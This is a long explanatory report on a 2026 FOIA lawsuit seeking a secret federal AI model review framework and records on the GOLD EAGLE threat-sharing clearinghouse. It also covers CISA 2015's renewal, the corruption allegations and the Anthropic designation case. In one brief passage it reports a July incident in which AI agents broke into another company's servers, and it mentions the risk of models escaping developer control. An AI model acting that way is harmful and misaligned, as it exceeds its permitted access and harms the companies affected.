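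In the summer of 2026, the future of CISA 2015 depended on which of two temporary funding bills Congress chose. The Senate's bill, passed on August 8, funded the government and extended the law until December 11. The House's bill ran until December 4 and did not extend the law. On September 1, the day Protect Democracy sued, the House approved the Senate's version, and President Trump was likely to sign it, according to Roll Call's *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat* (2026). September 30 passed without a lapse. In early November, the stopgap was keeping the law's protections in place, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026).

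CISA 2015 is therefore in force in early December 2026, but it will expire on December 11 unless Congress acts again.

A longer renewal has support from both parties, the administration and much of American business. The House put a ten-year extension into its version of the annual defense bill, and 35 business groups asked the negotiators on November 1 to keep it. The Senate's version does not include one. Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the responsible committee, will not support a long-term renewal unless Congress also restricts government efforts to influence what social media companies remove. He objects to the cybersecurity agency's past conduct, and Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of confusing the agency with the law.

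Another short extension looked more likely at the end of November. Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that lawmakers had only a few working days left and were discussing a new stopgap into February or March. Such a bill would have to renew CISA 2015 expressly, since the House's summer bill showed that Congress can fund the government and still let the law run out. If the stopgap omitted the renewal, GOLD EAGLE's agencies would stay open, but companies would lose the protections for anything they shared afterwards. If Congress passed nothing, the clearinghouse could lose both its funding and the legal cover its participants rely on.

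## The allegation of corruption and the evidence for it

Officials have not published which companies get early access to AI models or take part in GOLD EAGLE, or how they choose the companies. Some critics suspect that donations or political loyalty influence the choices. There is good evidence that President Trump follows donations closely, and a federal judge has found that his administration unlawfully punished one AI company. But nobody has published evidence that officials used the framework to reward a donor or a friend.

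### From a concern to a headline

In its records request of August 7, Protect Democracy asked whether the public could be confident that the government was acting in the public interest and not for "partisan or private pecuniary interests". It cited a July 30 Wall Street Journal article about Trump's fundraising, which it said covered AI companies and their customers. It wrote that these financial relationships "could bear on which companies receive favorable treatment". This is the most specific version of the allegation because it names a motive, but the group said only that such influence was possible.

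The lawsuit is vaguer, and donations come up only in the request letters attached to it. In paragraph 34 of its complaint, Protect Democracy argues mainly that secrecy defeats the usual checks on government, since Congress can't oversee a program it hasn't seen and an excluded company can't find out why it was excluded. The group raises undue influence and favoritism only at the end of the paragraph, and with regard to countries as well as companies. It had little reason to go further, because a FOIA requester doesn't have to prove wrongdoing and the group couldn't have supported a direct accusation.

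In a witness statement filed with the suit, Justin Hendrix, who edits the nonprofit news site Tech Policy Press, wrote that a secretive framework affecting extraordinarily wealthy companies "creates significant risks of corruption" (*Declaration of Justin Hendrix*, 2026). His site wanted to investigate whether access had favored "government insiders or benefactors", but it could not because it had no list of participants, no criteria, and no text to check officials' statements against.

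Hendrix's statement is good evidence that the secrecy stopped a journalist from pursuing a story. He made it under penalty of perjury, and neither side paid him for it. He did not offer it as evidence of favoritism, stating, "I do not assert that such favoritism has occurred."

Two days later, much of that caution had disappeared from the headlines, which presented an editor's statement that he could not investigate as an accusation by the plaintiff. Ars Technica wrote that the reviews "may hide corruption, lawsuit says", a line reproduced in Renascence's *Trump may be forced to reveal secret rules feds use* (2026). TechRadar's September 3 headline added "AI manipulation", a phrase the article never explains. On the French site Developpez, the headline of *Trump pourrait être contraint de dévoiler les règles secrètes* attributed to the complaint a suspicion that the reviews conceal acts of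 corruption.

TechRadar also quoted Representative Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, accusing Trump of being "too busy cashing in to protect our jobs or national security." Casar posted that on August 3, four weeks before the suit, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. In the same post, he wrote that Trump "took millions from AI billionaires" and had set up a voluntary review that no one had seen.

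Casar accused Trump of taking money from the AI industry and then failing to regulate it, which would benefit AI companies in general. His post did not connect any payment to a decision about a model. Protect Democracy instead worries that officials could use their great power over AI companies to help some and hurt others.

*Trump's AI Framework Is So Bad* (2026), an article on the technology blog Techdirt, speculates that the framework was secret because it would reveal whom the administration had allowed to write it. Three leading developers did comment on a draft, but the executive order called for such consultation, so it is not suspicious in itself. A rule in the final text that helped those three companies against smaller competitors would be more troubling.

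### How a favor could stay hidden

Take Alder again, the imaginary developer with a covered model. Suppose that two security companies, Birch and Cedar, both want to become trusted partners. A favor could work like this:

1. Early access is worth money. With the model, Birch could find flaws in its customers' systems weeks before Cedar could offer the same service.
2. Alder and the government choose the partners without published criteria, so officials can turn Cedar down without giving a reason.
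3. Birch's owner has donated to one of the president's projects. An official who knows this approves Birch and drops Cedar.
4. Nobody publishes the list. Cedar doesn't find out that Birch has the model, and may not even know that officials considered its own name.
5. The donation may be secret too, in which case a reporter who suspected a connection would have neither half of it.

Officials could also favor a developer. Axios reported a loose definition of a covered model, which would let them decide that a friendly company's model isn't covered. They could also finish one company's review in a week and take the full 30 days over another's. A delay could be especially expensive for a company about to go public, and according to the complaint, two leading AI companies were reportedly preparing to do so. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported critics' warnings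 that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

A company that expected a slow review might donate just to be safe, even if no official proposed a deal or mentioned money.

A change in November made political influence somewhat easier to imagine. Staff at a Commerce Department center for AI safety had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which described concerns about the center's independence. If the center's staff help review models under the framework, the president's aides could hear about a finding in time to change it. However, the request for reports does not show that the White House dictates the results.

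All of this shows only that officials had the opportunity to act corruptly. An honest process run in secret would look the same from outside, with Birch getting the model, Cedar missing out, and nobody explaining why. The secrecy is therefore poor evidence of corruption, but it also means that the lack of published evidence does little to clear the officials.

No whistleblower has come forward in four months, which is some evidence against widespread favoritism but hardly any against an occasional favor. A secret gets harder to keep as more people share it, and the June list of organizations allowed to use Mythos 5 had about 100 names, according to Hendrix. The framework's main terms reached reporters on the day of the industry briefing, and a rejected company would have a reason to complain. But Hendrix points out that insiders face confidentiality expectations, and a company that hopes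 to get the next model early has its own reason to stay quiet.

### Donations to the president's projects

The evidence of a motive comes mostly from the Wall Street Journal. According to the opening of its article, reprinted in The Currency's *The boss wants this money*, Trump calls his fundraiser, Meredith O'Rourke, almost every night to ask which companies and donors have paid, how much, and which haven't. He often tells her to ask for more than she had planned, $5 million from some donors and $50 million from others. He also gives her names of people to call, many of whom he has recently met. O'Rourke then tells companies that the president asked her to call for the donation, according to NDTV's summary of the article.

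An executive who meets the president may well want something from the government, and could take a call from the president's fundraiser soon afterwards as a request to pay for it. The article does not establish that the executives who paid got what they wanted.

The Journal estimated that Trump had raised more than $800 million from corporate donors during his second term, Common Dreams reported. A Journal article two weeks earlier, summarized in Political Wire's *Trump Raises Over $780 Million for Second Term* (2026), described a network of nonprofits, cultural institutions and committees that Trump and his allies control. Companies seeking contracts or favorable policies had put millions into these funds, according to the extract in beSpacific's *The Mystery Money Powering Trump's Second Term*.

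The Journal also found that the fundraising appeared to be legal. No law limits how much a president can raise for nonprofits such as those behind the new White House ballroom and his presidential library, and in most of these transactions the donors don't have to be publicly disclosed. The legal position would be different if an official had made a decision in exchange for a gift. Critics quoted by Common Dreams compared the operation to a protection racket, but Amanda Carpenter, a writer and editor at Protect Democracy, made her criticism conditional: "If a politician is selling access and favors, CEOs aren't off the hook".

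There is much less detail about AI companies. Common Dreams reported that some of them gave to Trump's 2024 campaign and to the ballroom, a $600 million project by August 2026, but it did not break the donations down by company. Fundraisers were already approaching technology companies in October 2025, when the ballroom's price was $300 million. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Ballroom Fundraising Taps Cash From Crypto, Tech Allies* (2025) reported that O'Rourke's team was asking for money from executives and corporations that had funded the campaign and the inauguration.

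Some AI companies have donated, and the president cares who donates. Proving corruption in the framework would require showing that a donor got better treatment than a similar company that hadn't donated. The events of June provide little evidence of this, because the government intervened over new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Without knowing what each company gave, and when, nobody can tell whether money affected the treatment of either.

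The donors who matter most may be trusted partners rather than AI developers. Trusted partners are organizations that use the models, and they far outnumber the leading developers. A bank or a security company could have donated for reasons unrelated to AI, long before it wanted early access to a model. Any search for favors would have to include donations from both partners and developers.

### The punishment of Anthropic

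There is better evidence that the administration has misused its power over an AI company. In February 2026, Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to promise not to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use it without conditions set by the company. After Anthropic made the dispute public, Trump banned its products throughout the government. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally applied to companies from hostile countries. Anthropic sued in California and Washington.

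On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in Northern California ruled mostly for Anthropic. As FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reported, she called the measures "illegal and baseless" and reached three main conclusions:

- The government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment.
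- It had denied the company the notice that due process requires.
- Hegseth had not followed the established procedure, which made his designation arbitrary.

Lin did not believe the national security explanation. The government was discussing the use of Mythos in sensitive settings at the same time, which she found inconsistent with "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur". *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she found the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. She sided with the government on some points, rejecting Anthropic's separation-of-powers argument and its claims against agencies that had not acted on the ban or had done so only temporarily.

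The Justice Department did not immediately say whether it would appeal. A month later, on September 25, the government won the other case when the federal appeals court in Washington found "ample support" for the Pentagon's label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

That decision did not overturn Lin's. *Anthropic诉特朗普政府受挫*, an article by 杨 on a Chinese financial news site, explains that the two cases concerned different laws. The law in the California case covers opponents who might deliberately sabotage or infiltrate government systems. Under the broader law in the Washington case, a company can be a risk without meaning any harm. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who wrote for the majority, said the court did not disagree with Lin's conclusion. Lin's order was still in force after the Washington ruling, and Anthropic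 was considering whether to seek further review.

One court has found retaliation, and another has upheld a similar label on a separate legal basis. Lin's finding matters more for the corruption allegation because it shows that senior officials were willing to punish an AI company for disagreeing with them and to give national security as the reason. Protect Democracy relies on this history when it argues on its case page that the administration retaliated against AI companies "for holding red lines" on the use of their technology. It also mentions a "documented history" of setting companies against one another for favorable treatment, but gives no examples.

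The ruling is weaker evidence about the framework. It concerned a government-wide ban on buying Anthropic's products and a Pentagon designation, both months before Trump ordered the review. Lin found that the government was punishing the company for its public criticism, which does not show that it took money from companies it favored.

Anthropic's later treatment isn't consistent with simple revenge either. Officials consulted the company about the framework while its lawsuits were pending. According to a headline published with 杨's article, the Commerce Secretary said in early September that Anthropic had settled its differences with the government, but the Pentagon replied that the company was still on its risk list.

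The June directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is harder to judge. The administration issued it during the dispute, and Lin later found that the administration had retaliated against the same company. The official reason was a concern that the models' security restrictions could fail. FedScoop reported that the two sides agreed on new safeguards within a few weeks, which suggests there was a real technical problem. Retaliation may still have influenced the severity of the order, but Lin did not rule on that question.

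### The administration's replies

The administration's public replies are mostly about secrecy. According to TechRadar, the White House has argued that parts of the evaluation have to stay secret because national security tests could contain classified information. In August, an official told Axios that the government was talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which partly answers the complaint that only a few insiders were involved.

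The White House has also denied giving OpenAI a "green light" to release GPT-5.6. It says developers don't need federal approval, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Admin Has the Concept of a Plan for AI Safety Rules*. If that is true, officials have much less to sell to a developer. But a developer could reasonably doubt that approval is unnecessary after the June directive. The denial also does not cover the trusted partners, whom the government does help to choose.

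There are several innocent explanations for the secrecy. Mitchell reported that its defenders have cited national security and said the document was still evolving. A Semafor columnist suggested that "there isn't a ball to hide yet", meaning that the science of testing AI models is too immature for officials to have much of a method. The withheld framework is only seven pages long, which fits that explanation. Officials with nothing corrupt to conceal might still keep the document private for fear that outsiders would find it thin.

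According to Bot Mutiny, officials wrote in October that they had derived the partners' names from confidential customer lists supplied by AI companies. Companies often keep such lists from their competitors. If the AI companies proposed most of the partners, officials had less opportunity to add a friend, though they could still have removed a company they disliked.

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Mitchell that the government might have good reasons to classify the benchmark but had "no good reason to hide how the program works." His criticism is fair whether or not there was corruption. Caution, commercial confidentiality and possible embarrassment are enough to explain what officials have done, though they don't show that the officials chose the partners fairly.

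### Which records could test the suspicion

Some of the records Protect Democracy wants would be more useful for this purpose than others.

| Record | What would strengthen the suspicion | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| The framework's text | No criteria for choosing partners, or a power for political officials to overrule the reviewers | Clear criteria and a duty to record the reasons for each choice |
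| Messages identifying the trusted partners | Companies with no obvious need for early access, especially if officials added them soon after a donation | Mostly banks, utilities and security companies with a clear reason to test the model |
| GOLD EAGLE's participation terms | Better terms for particular companies without a security reason | The same terms for everyone |
| Records of the programs' legal authority | Very little, since a program can lack legal authority without being corrupt | Very little, since officials can abuse a lawful program |

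The list of partners would be the most useful evidence, but finding donors on it would not prove much. Suppose that officials approved 100 companies, and 30 of them had donated to the president's projects. If 30 percent of all the qualified companies they considered had donated, officials approved donors and non-donors at the same rate. If only 10 percent had donated, donors would be three times as common among the approved companies as among the qualified candidates, and officials would need to explain the difference.

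That comparison requires the names of the companies that officials turned down. In its August letter, Protect Democracy asked for records of companies "considered for participation" in the framework. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, it narrowed the request in September to four categories, which cover the documents identifying the trusted partners but no longer mention companies that officials only considered. Protect Democracy could therefore win the records it still wants and be unable to make the comparison.

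The list of donors also has gaps. The contract for ballroom donations allows anonymous gifts, so a partner that doesn't appear among the known donors might still have given. The advocacy group Public Citizen sued to obtain that contract, and one of its staff called anonymous donations "the heart of this agreement", according to Common Dreams. Kathleen Clark, a law professor who specializes in government ethics, said the contract's review for conflicts of interest was so narrow that it was "nothing more than a sham".

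The best evidence of a corrupt deal may be outside agency files. FOIA doesn't cover an unrecorded phone call, a private fundraiser's own notes, or papers that only the president's closest aides hold. Uncovering those would probably take a witness or an investigator with the power to demand evidence, such as a congressional committee. Such evidence could also help Protect Democracy in court, because officials are not allowed to classify information to conceal wrongdoing.

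## The records request and the argument for fast release

Protect Democracy requested the records on August 7, 2026, four days after a White House official said the framework was finished. By September 1 no agency had released any records, so the group asked a judge to order expedited processing and set a deadline of September 30. It had a good case for expedited processing but a weaker one for the September 30 deadline, because California's lawmakers had already voted on the bill the group hoped to inform, and Congress was about to postpone the expiry of CISA 2015.

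### The six categories

Protect Democracy sent the same list to all four agencies. It asked for:

1. the complete text of the review framework;
2. any records identifying the companies that take part in the framework, or that officials invited or considered;
3. any records identifying the legal authority for the framework;
4. any records identifying the terms on which companies take part in GOLD EAGLE;
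5. any records identifying the companies that take part in GOLD EAGLE, or that officials invited or considered;
6. any records identifying the legal authority for GOLD EAGLE.

It also wanted records of how each agency handled the request, such as the search terms its staff used.

The group's lawyers describe these requests as narrow. The request for the framework's text is narrow, since it covers a single finished document that officials had discussed with companies three days earlier, but the other requests are broader. An email that mentions one possible participant in passing could count as a record "identifying" a company, and the group asked the agencies to search text messages, voicemail, meeting notes and employees' personal email accounts. An official could probably find the framework in minutes, but a search for every company that anyone had considered might take weeks, so the agencies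 would have found it harder to delay a request for the framework alone.

### What the agencies had done by September 1

The agencies had 10 calendar days, until August 17, to decide whether to expedite the requests. Both White House offices wrote back that afternoon, six minutes apart. The *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (2026), by the Protect Democracy lawyer who signed the requests, includes their replies as attachments.

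ONCD gave the request a tracking number and wrote that it would respond "in more than 20 days due to limited resources". The letter did not mention expedited processing or the group's request for a fee waiver. El-Mallawany treated it as a refusal to expedite and emailed an appeal the next day. ONCD had not answered the appeal by September 1. A requester can sue over either a refusal to expedite or a failure to answer, so it makes little difference which the letter was. A federal judge in Washington held in 2004 that a requester need not appeal within the agency before suing over a refusal to expedite.

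ONCD attributed the delay to a general shortage of staff, which is not one of the unusual circumstances that allow extra time under FOIA. It could plausibly have cited a need to consult other agencies instead, since several worked on the framework.

Ten days after the request, OSTP replied that it could not accept requests sent as attachments and asked the group to paste the text into an email. El-Mallawany took another eight days to resend it, at 11:09 p.m. on August 25. This delay was awkward for a group claiming urgency, because it pushed back OSTP's deadlines for no apparent reason.

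Neither BIS nor the Treasury had acknowledged the request, apart from an automated confirmation from the government's FOIA website for the BIS request.

| Agency | Response by September 1 | Deadline to decide on expediting | Deadline to answer the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONCD | A letter saying it needed more than 20 days | August 17 | September 4 |
| OSTP | An email asking for the request in another format | September 4 | September 23 |
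| BIS | None | August 17 | September 4 |
| Treasury | None | August 17 | September 4 |

The deadlines in the last column are 20 working days after each agency received the request. OSTP's count starts from August 25 and skips Labor Day.

### What the calendar meant for the two counts

On September 1, Count I, on expedited processing, was ready for a judge against three of the four agencies. The fourth, OSTP, still had three days to decide whether to expedite. Count II, on the missing records, was three days early against ONCD, BIS and the Treasury and 22 days early against OSTP.

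This matters because a requester normally has to use an agency's internal appeal before suing over records. The requester can skip that step once the agency misses its deadline, but until then the agency can argue that the suit came too soon. A judge could therefore have dismissed Count II. Protect Democracy could have refiled it the following week against three of the agencies, so a dismissal would have done it little harm. The issue soon stopped mattering in practice, because the government did not give its answer on the records until October 30, well after every date in the table.

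To meet the 20-day deadline, an agency must do more than acknowledge a request. In a 2013 case against the Federal Election Commission, the appeals court in Washington held that an agency must gather and review the records, tell the requester what it will release or withhold and why, and explain how to appeal. ONCD's letter of August 17 would not have met this requirement because it gave no decision about any record.

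The draft order that Protect Democracy gave the judge would have required every agency to finish searching by September 15, eight days before OSTP's ordinary deadline. The judge could justify the earlier date only by first finding that the request deserved expedited treatment.

### The test for going first

To show a compelling need, Protect Democracy had to prove that it mainly works to inform the public and that there was some urgency in telling people what the government was doing.

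The group could easily show that it informs the public. The federal district court in Washington had found that it qualified in two cases, in 2017 and 2020. Its newsletter has about 48,000 subscribers. On the day it sent the requests, it published an article by El-Mallawany and a colleague called "Autocratic Capture Comes for AI". The title suggests that the group had made up its mind about the government's conduct before seeing the records, but advocacy groups can qualify too.

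Urgency is harder to show. In *Al-Fayed v. CIA* (2001), the appeals court in Washington set out a test with three parts:

- The request must concern a matter of current exigency to the American public.
- Delay must threaten a significant recognized interest.
- The request must concern federal government activity.

The review of AI models is plainly government activity. It was also current, since officials had finished the framework less than a week before the request and reporters were covering it closely. Judges often treat heavy press coverage as a sign of urgency. Protect Democracy's lawyers quoted the government's descriptions of GOLD EAGLE, including Defense Secretary Hegseth's claim that it was "the vanguard of America's cyber defense". They recognized that the real dispute was over the remaining question of what the public would lose through delay.

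The lawyers relied on the test from *Al-Fayed* without mentioning that the requester, Mohamed Al-Fayed, lost. He wanted American intelligence records about the 1997 car crash that killed his son Dodi and Princess Diana. The court accepted that the subject might still be newsworthy, but the events were several years old and no longer part of "a currently unfolding story". Protect Democracy's request was much stronger on this point.

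The Commerce Department, which contains BIS, also has rules for expediting requests about matters of exceptional media interest that raise "questions about the Government's integrity which affect public confidence". The suspicion of favoritism could have helped the group directly on this ground, because it would have needed to show widespread interest in the question rather than prove any wrongdoing. The lawyers mentioned this ground only in footnotes. It would have worked best against BIS, which probably did not have the most useful records about the framework.

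### When judges have ordered fast release

When a request deserves expedited processing, FOIA requires the agency to process it "as soon as practicable" but does not automatically set a fixed date. To get one, Protect Democracy asked for a preliminary injunction. A judge deciding whether to grant an injunction weighs four factors: whether the plaintiff is likely to win, whether the plaintiff would suffer irreparable harm without the order, whether the order would hurt others, and whether it would serve the public interest.

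The first two factors overlap heavily in a case like this. If the records will be useless after a certain date, the request is urgent, and missing the date does harm that a later victory can't repair. Fast release is most likely to hurt other requesters, who have to wait longer, as Protect Democracy acknowledged. It also argued that agencies serve the public interest by obeying FOIA and releasing information in time for a debate.

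Three of the cases its lawyers cited show what has persuaded judges:

- In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Justice* (2006), a privacy group wanted the legal justifications for President George W. Bush's warrantless wiretapping program while Congress was holding hearings on it. The court ordered fast processing. It presumed that an agency should produce records within 20 days once a request qualifies for expedited treatment, unless the agency can show that this is impracticable.
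- In *Brennan Center v. Department of Commerce* (2020), a policy institute wanted records about the census while the government was still working on the count and on dividing House seats among the states. The judge found that the harm from delay would be "beyond remediation" once that process ended, and granted an injunction.
- In *Leadership Conference on Civil Rights v. Gonzales* (2005), the court ordered the release of data on how the Justice Department had handled election-related civil rights violations, so that the public would have it before parts of the Voting Rights Act expired. Those provisions had until 2007 to run.

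The voting rights case is the closest to Protect Democracy's argument about CISA 2015, because both involved a law that Congress had to renew. It also suggests that a deadline doesn't have to be only weeks away.

Judges have also refused to order fast release. In 2014, the Electronic Privacy Information Center sought another injunction against the Justice Department, this time for reports to Congress about surveillance that records which numbers a phone contacts. The department had agreed to expedite the request but missed the 20-day deadline. Judge Ketanji Brown Jackson, now a Supreme Court justice, denied the motion. She held that a missed deadline lets a requester go to court, where a judge can supervise the agency's progress, but does not entitle the requester to the records immediately. She also found that the group had not shown irreparable harm.

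The 2014 decision would have helped the government. Protect Democracy could show that three agencies had missed a deadline for deciding whether to expedite, but it needed other grounds for the September 30 date. Its lawyers offered three: the expiry of CISA 2015, how quickly developers release new models, and decisions that lawmakers and businesses were about to make.

### The September 30 deadline in Congress

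CISA 2015, which protects companies that share information through GOLD EAGLE, was due to expire on September 30. The lawyers argued that Congress could not sensibly decide whether to renew it without knowing how GOLD EAGLE worked. Members might want to extend the protections, let them lapse if they disliked the program, or add rules for AI.

This was the group's best argument for a fixed date when it filed, but the House voted that same day for the bill that extended the law to December 11. The lawyers had expected an extension and argued that the debate would stay urgent. El-Mallawany pointed out that Congress would have only a few weeks of working time before the new deadline.

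She was right that the debate would continue, but the extension removed the particular reason for wanting the records by September 30. The government answered on October 30, six weeks before the new expiry date. If it had released the records then, Congress could still have used them.

The argument also applies to only half of the request. CISA 2015 matters to GOLD EAGLE, but its expiry was not a reason to release the review framework by the same date.

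### The pace of new models

The lawyers wrote that AI developers release new models every few weeks or months, and that each release "likely" goes through the secret review. They wrote "likely" because outsiders can't check. If they were right, the government was applying rules to one important product after another before anyone else could examine those rules. They added that a July incident in which AI agents broke into another company's servers had made the public more concerned about how the government tests models.

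The lawyers also cited a statement in which nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI development might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. This statement adds less to the argument for fast release, because in the quoted passage the employees ask the government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development and do not ask it to publish the framework.

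The pace of releases is a strong reason to expedite the request, because it shows that the story was still unfolding, but it does not point to a particular deadline. Records released in November would come too late for people judging a September model but would still help with a December one. The census case, by contrast, involved a single process that the public could no longer influence after it ended. A judge could reasonably have put this request ahead of others without ordering the agencies to finish by September 30.

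### California's AI bill

The lawyers' most specific example was a California bill, SB 813, which creates a voluntary system in which the state approves independent organizations to assess the risks of AI models. State Senator Josh Becker, a Democrat who had voted for the bill, wrote in the *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker* (2026) that California's standards might cover some of the same ground as the federal framework, including cybersecurity and the risk that a model acts on its own or escapes its developer's control. He wrote that lawmakers had to decide whether to copy the federal approach, add to it or depart from it, and that they could not align California's standards with a framework they could not see.

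Becker was also concerned that California was legislating under a threat it couldn't assess, because federal officials had reportedly suggested that federal law might override state AI laws. People in his district, which includes part of Silicon Valley, were asking whether another sudden shutdown like the one in June could happen, and he couldn't tell them what the rules were.

He also cited California's SB 813 as proof that a government can develop voluntary AI standards in public. The state published every version of the bill and held open hearings. Consumer advocates objected to a provision linking certification to legal liability, and legislators publicly removed it. The comparison is fair for how rules are written, although a bill does not contain classified tests or lists of companies' customers.

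In a declaration signed on August 30, Becker wrote that the bill was still pending and that records "disclosed after adjournment cannot inform this session's votes." Both houses approved the final version that same day, with no votes against it in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). Protect Democracy filed its motion two days later, after the legislature had finished voting on the bill.

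The legislative session was also over. The California State Senate's calendar (2026) made August 31 the last day for either house to pass bills, and both houses adjourned on September 1, the day of the motion, according to RCRC's *State Senate and Assembly Conclude the 2025-26 Legislative Session* (2026). Becker's statement may well have been accurate when he signed it, but it was out of date by the time the lawyers repeated it in their brief.

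Their proposed schedule was too late to help with the votes. They asked for the records by September 30, a month after the last day for passing bills. The governor signed SB 813 on September 9, before their proposed deadline for finishing the search.

California's legislature passed a bill to assess AI safety risks despite the secrecy, and distrust of Washington may have helped the bill. When it passed, Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote it, argued that California had to take the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so", according to his office's *Legislature Approves McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

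Becker also argued, more convincingly, that California would still need the federal text after the session, when officials put the law into practice. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set up the system, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The agency must convene working groups to help identify standards, and those groups could use the federal framework to avoid giving developers conflicting instructions. But they have more than a year to do the work, so they could wait well past September 30 for the text.

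The final law also differs from the bill Becker described. He wrote that it would establish an AI standards and safety commission, but legislators had already dropped the commission and given its work to the Government Operations Agency. They last amended the bill on August 26, four days before he signed.

Protect Democracy's lawyers also quoted investors and the head of a software company, who said they had to make expensive choices without knowing the federal rules. Those choices are hard to reverse, so delay could do real damage. But businesses make such choices all the time, and September 30 had no particular significance for them.

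### How fast the answer came

The government answered 84 days after the original request, a month later than Protect Democracy had wanted. This was slow by FOIA's deadlines but quick by current standards. The Department of Education takes on average more than twice as long to answer a simple request.

Federal agencies are struggling with the volume of FOIA requests. They received a record 1.7 million in the latest fiscal year with available figures, up by a million from a decade earlier, Adam Marshall wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The backlog also reached a record. Marshall, who has litigated requests for journalists for more than ten years, wrote that many reporters now use FOIA only for projects with very long deadlines, such as books.

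Going to court does not always speed up the release of records. In a March report to the judge in *Campaign Legal Center v. DHS* (2026), the parties explained that the Department of Homeland Security could not finish reviewing or releasing records because its funding had lapsed on February 14 and its FOIA staff were on furlough. The lawyers representing the department were still working because the Justice Department had funding. The parties proposed to report back in late April.

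The lawsuit probably sped up ONCD's answer. In its August letter, the office had cited limited resources and given no date for a decision. Protect Democracy also made the request easier to process by narrowing it in September, so the lawsuit may not be the only reason the answer came sooner.

The backlogs give Protect Democracy a good reason to seek faster release, but they also mean that moving its request ahead does more harm to everyone else waiting. The judge in the census case accepted that harm, writing that the "extraordinary circumstances" justified "such line-cutting". Protect Democracy's request concerned an important new government program, so it had a fair claim to similar treatment. But people who can't afford a lawyer have little chance of having their requests moved ahead.

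### Why speed does not win the records

A court order for faster release would not have removed the exemptions. Protect Democracy's draft order covered only "non-exempt records", so the government could have obeyed it on September 30 by withholding every page, provided its exemptions were valid.

Fast processing may not settle a dispute over records. In the wiretapping case, the Electronic Privacy Information Center won an order for fast processing in 2006, but the Justice Department kept withholding important legal memos about the program, and the litigation over them lasted for years.

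Protect Democracy faced the same problem on October 30, when the government withheld all 30 records in full, 60 pages altogether, as Bot Mutiny reported. The faster refusal still had some value, because the group now had an index of the withheld records and the exemption claimed for each. It could start contesting the government's reasons instead of waiting in the queue to learn them.

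## What the government found and withheld

Two weeks after it sued, Protect Democracy agreed to ask for fewer records, and the dispute shifted from how soon the government would answer to what it could keep secret. On October 30, ONCD replied for all four defendants and withheld every record they had found. But it had to list the records, and the list shows the government was clearing companies for early access to AI models five weeks before it finished the framework.

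### The September agreement

On September 15, the two sides filed a joint status report, a document that tells the judge where a case stands. In it, according to Bot Mutiny, Protect Democracy cut its six categories to four:

1. the text of the framework;
2. records given to AI companies that disclose the terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE;
3. the documents identifying the trusted partners;
4. records identifying the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE.

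The group gave up its request for the names of GOLD EAGLE's participants. It also narrowed its request for the clearinghouse's terms to documents that officials had given to AI companies, which excluded terms offered only to a bank or a power company. With these changes, the agencies could answer the request without searching everyone's email for passing mentions of a company.

It is less clear what the government promised. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration declined to produce key documents "despite an agreement" with the group, but the refusal may not have broken that agreement. In a typical FOIA agreement, an agency commits to searching for records and releasing whatever isn't exempt, usually by a certain date. It seldom gives up its exemptions in advance. If this agreement was typical, the government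 could withhold every page under valid exemptions and still comply.

Nobody has reported a ruling on the motion for a preliminary injunction. The plaintiffs had asked the judge to make the agencies hurry, but a ruling became less necessary once the two sides agreed on a smaller request. Plaintiffs often withdraw such a motion or put it on hold at that point, which is probably what happened here.

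The AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) wrote on September 15, in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, that the government had also sent Protect Democracy 132 pages of records, which the group shared with him. The pages probably disclosed little, since his subtitle was "Very partly" and he wrote that the first page "very much sets the tone for the rest". It is unclear which agency sent them or how much they overlap with the records in the October letter. At least one record in that letter was not among the 132 pages, because it dates from September 17.

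### The October letter

In its letter, ONCD withheld 30 records in full, a total of 60 pages. The office wrote that it could not reasonably separate any part of them for release. *White House withholds AI testing framework records* (Reed, 2026) gives the same totals. ONCD sent the letter with a *Vaughn* index, a list of the withheld records and exemptions, which Protect Democracy had requested in August in its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026). Agencies often don't provide one until they ask a judge to rule.

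Protect Democracy posted both documents. Bot Mutiny summarized the entries as follows:

| Record | Date | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31, 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | May 24, 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners | June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

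Under Exemption 1, the government claims that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Its Exemption 3 claim relies on CISA 2015, and its Exemption 4 claim on business confidentiality. Under Exemption 5, it claims three privileges, which protect presidential communications, discussions before a decision, and lawyers' advice to their clients.

The government claims Exemption 1 for the framework, arguing that its release would make the public less safe, although a White House official had implied in August that the document was unclassified. It doesn't claim that exemption for the draft order, its only record about the legal authority for the two programs.

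### The seven-page framework

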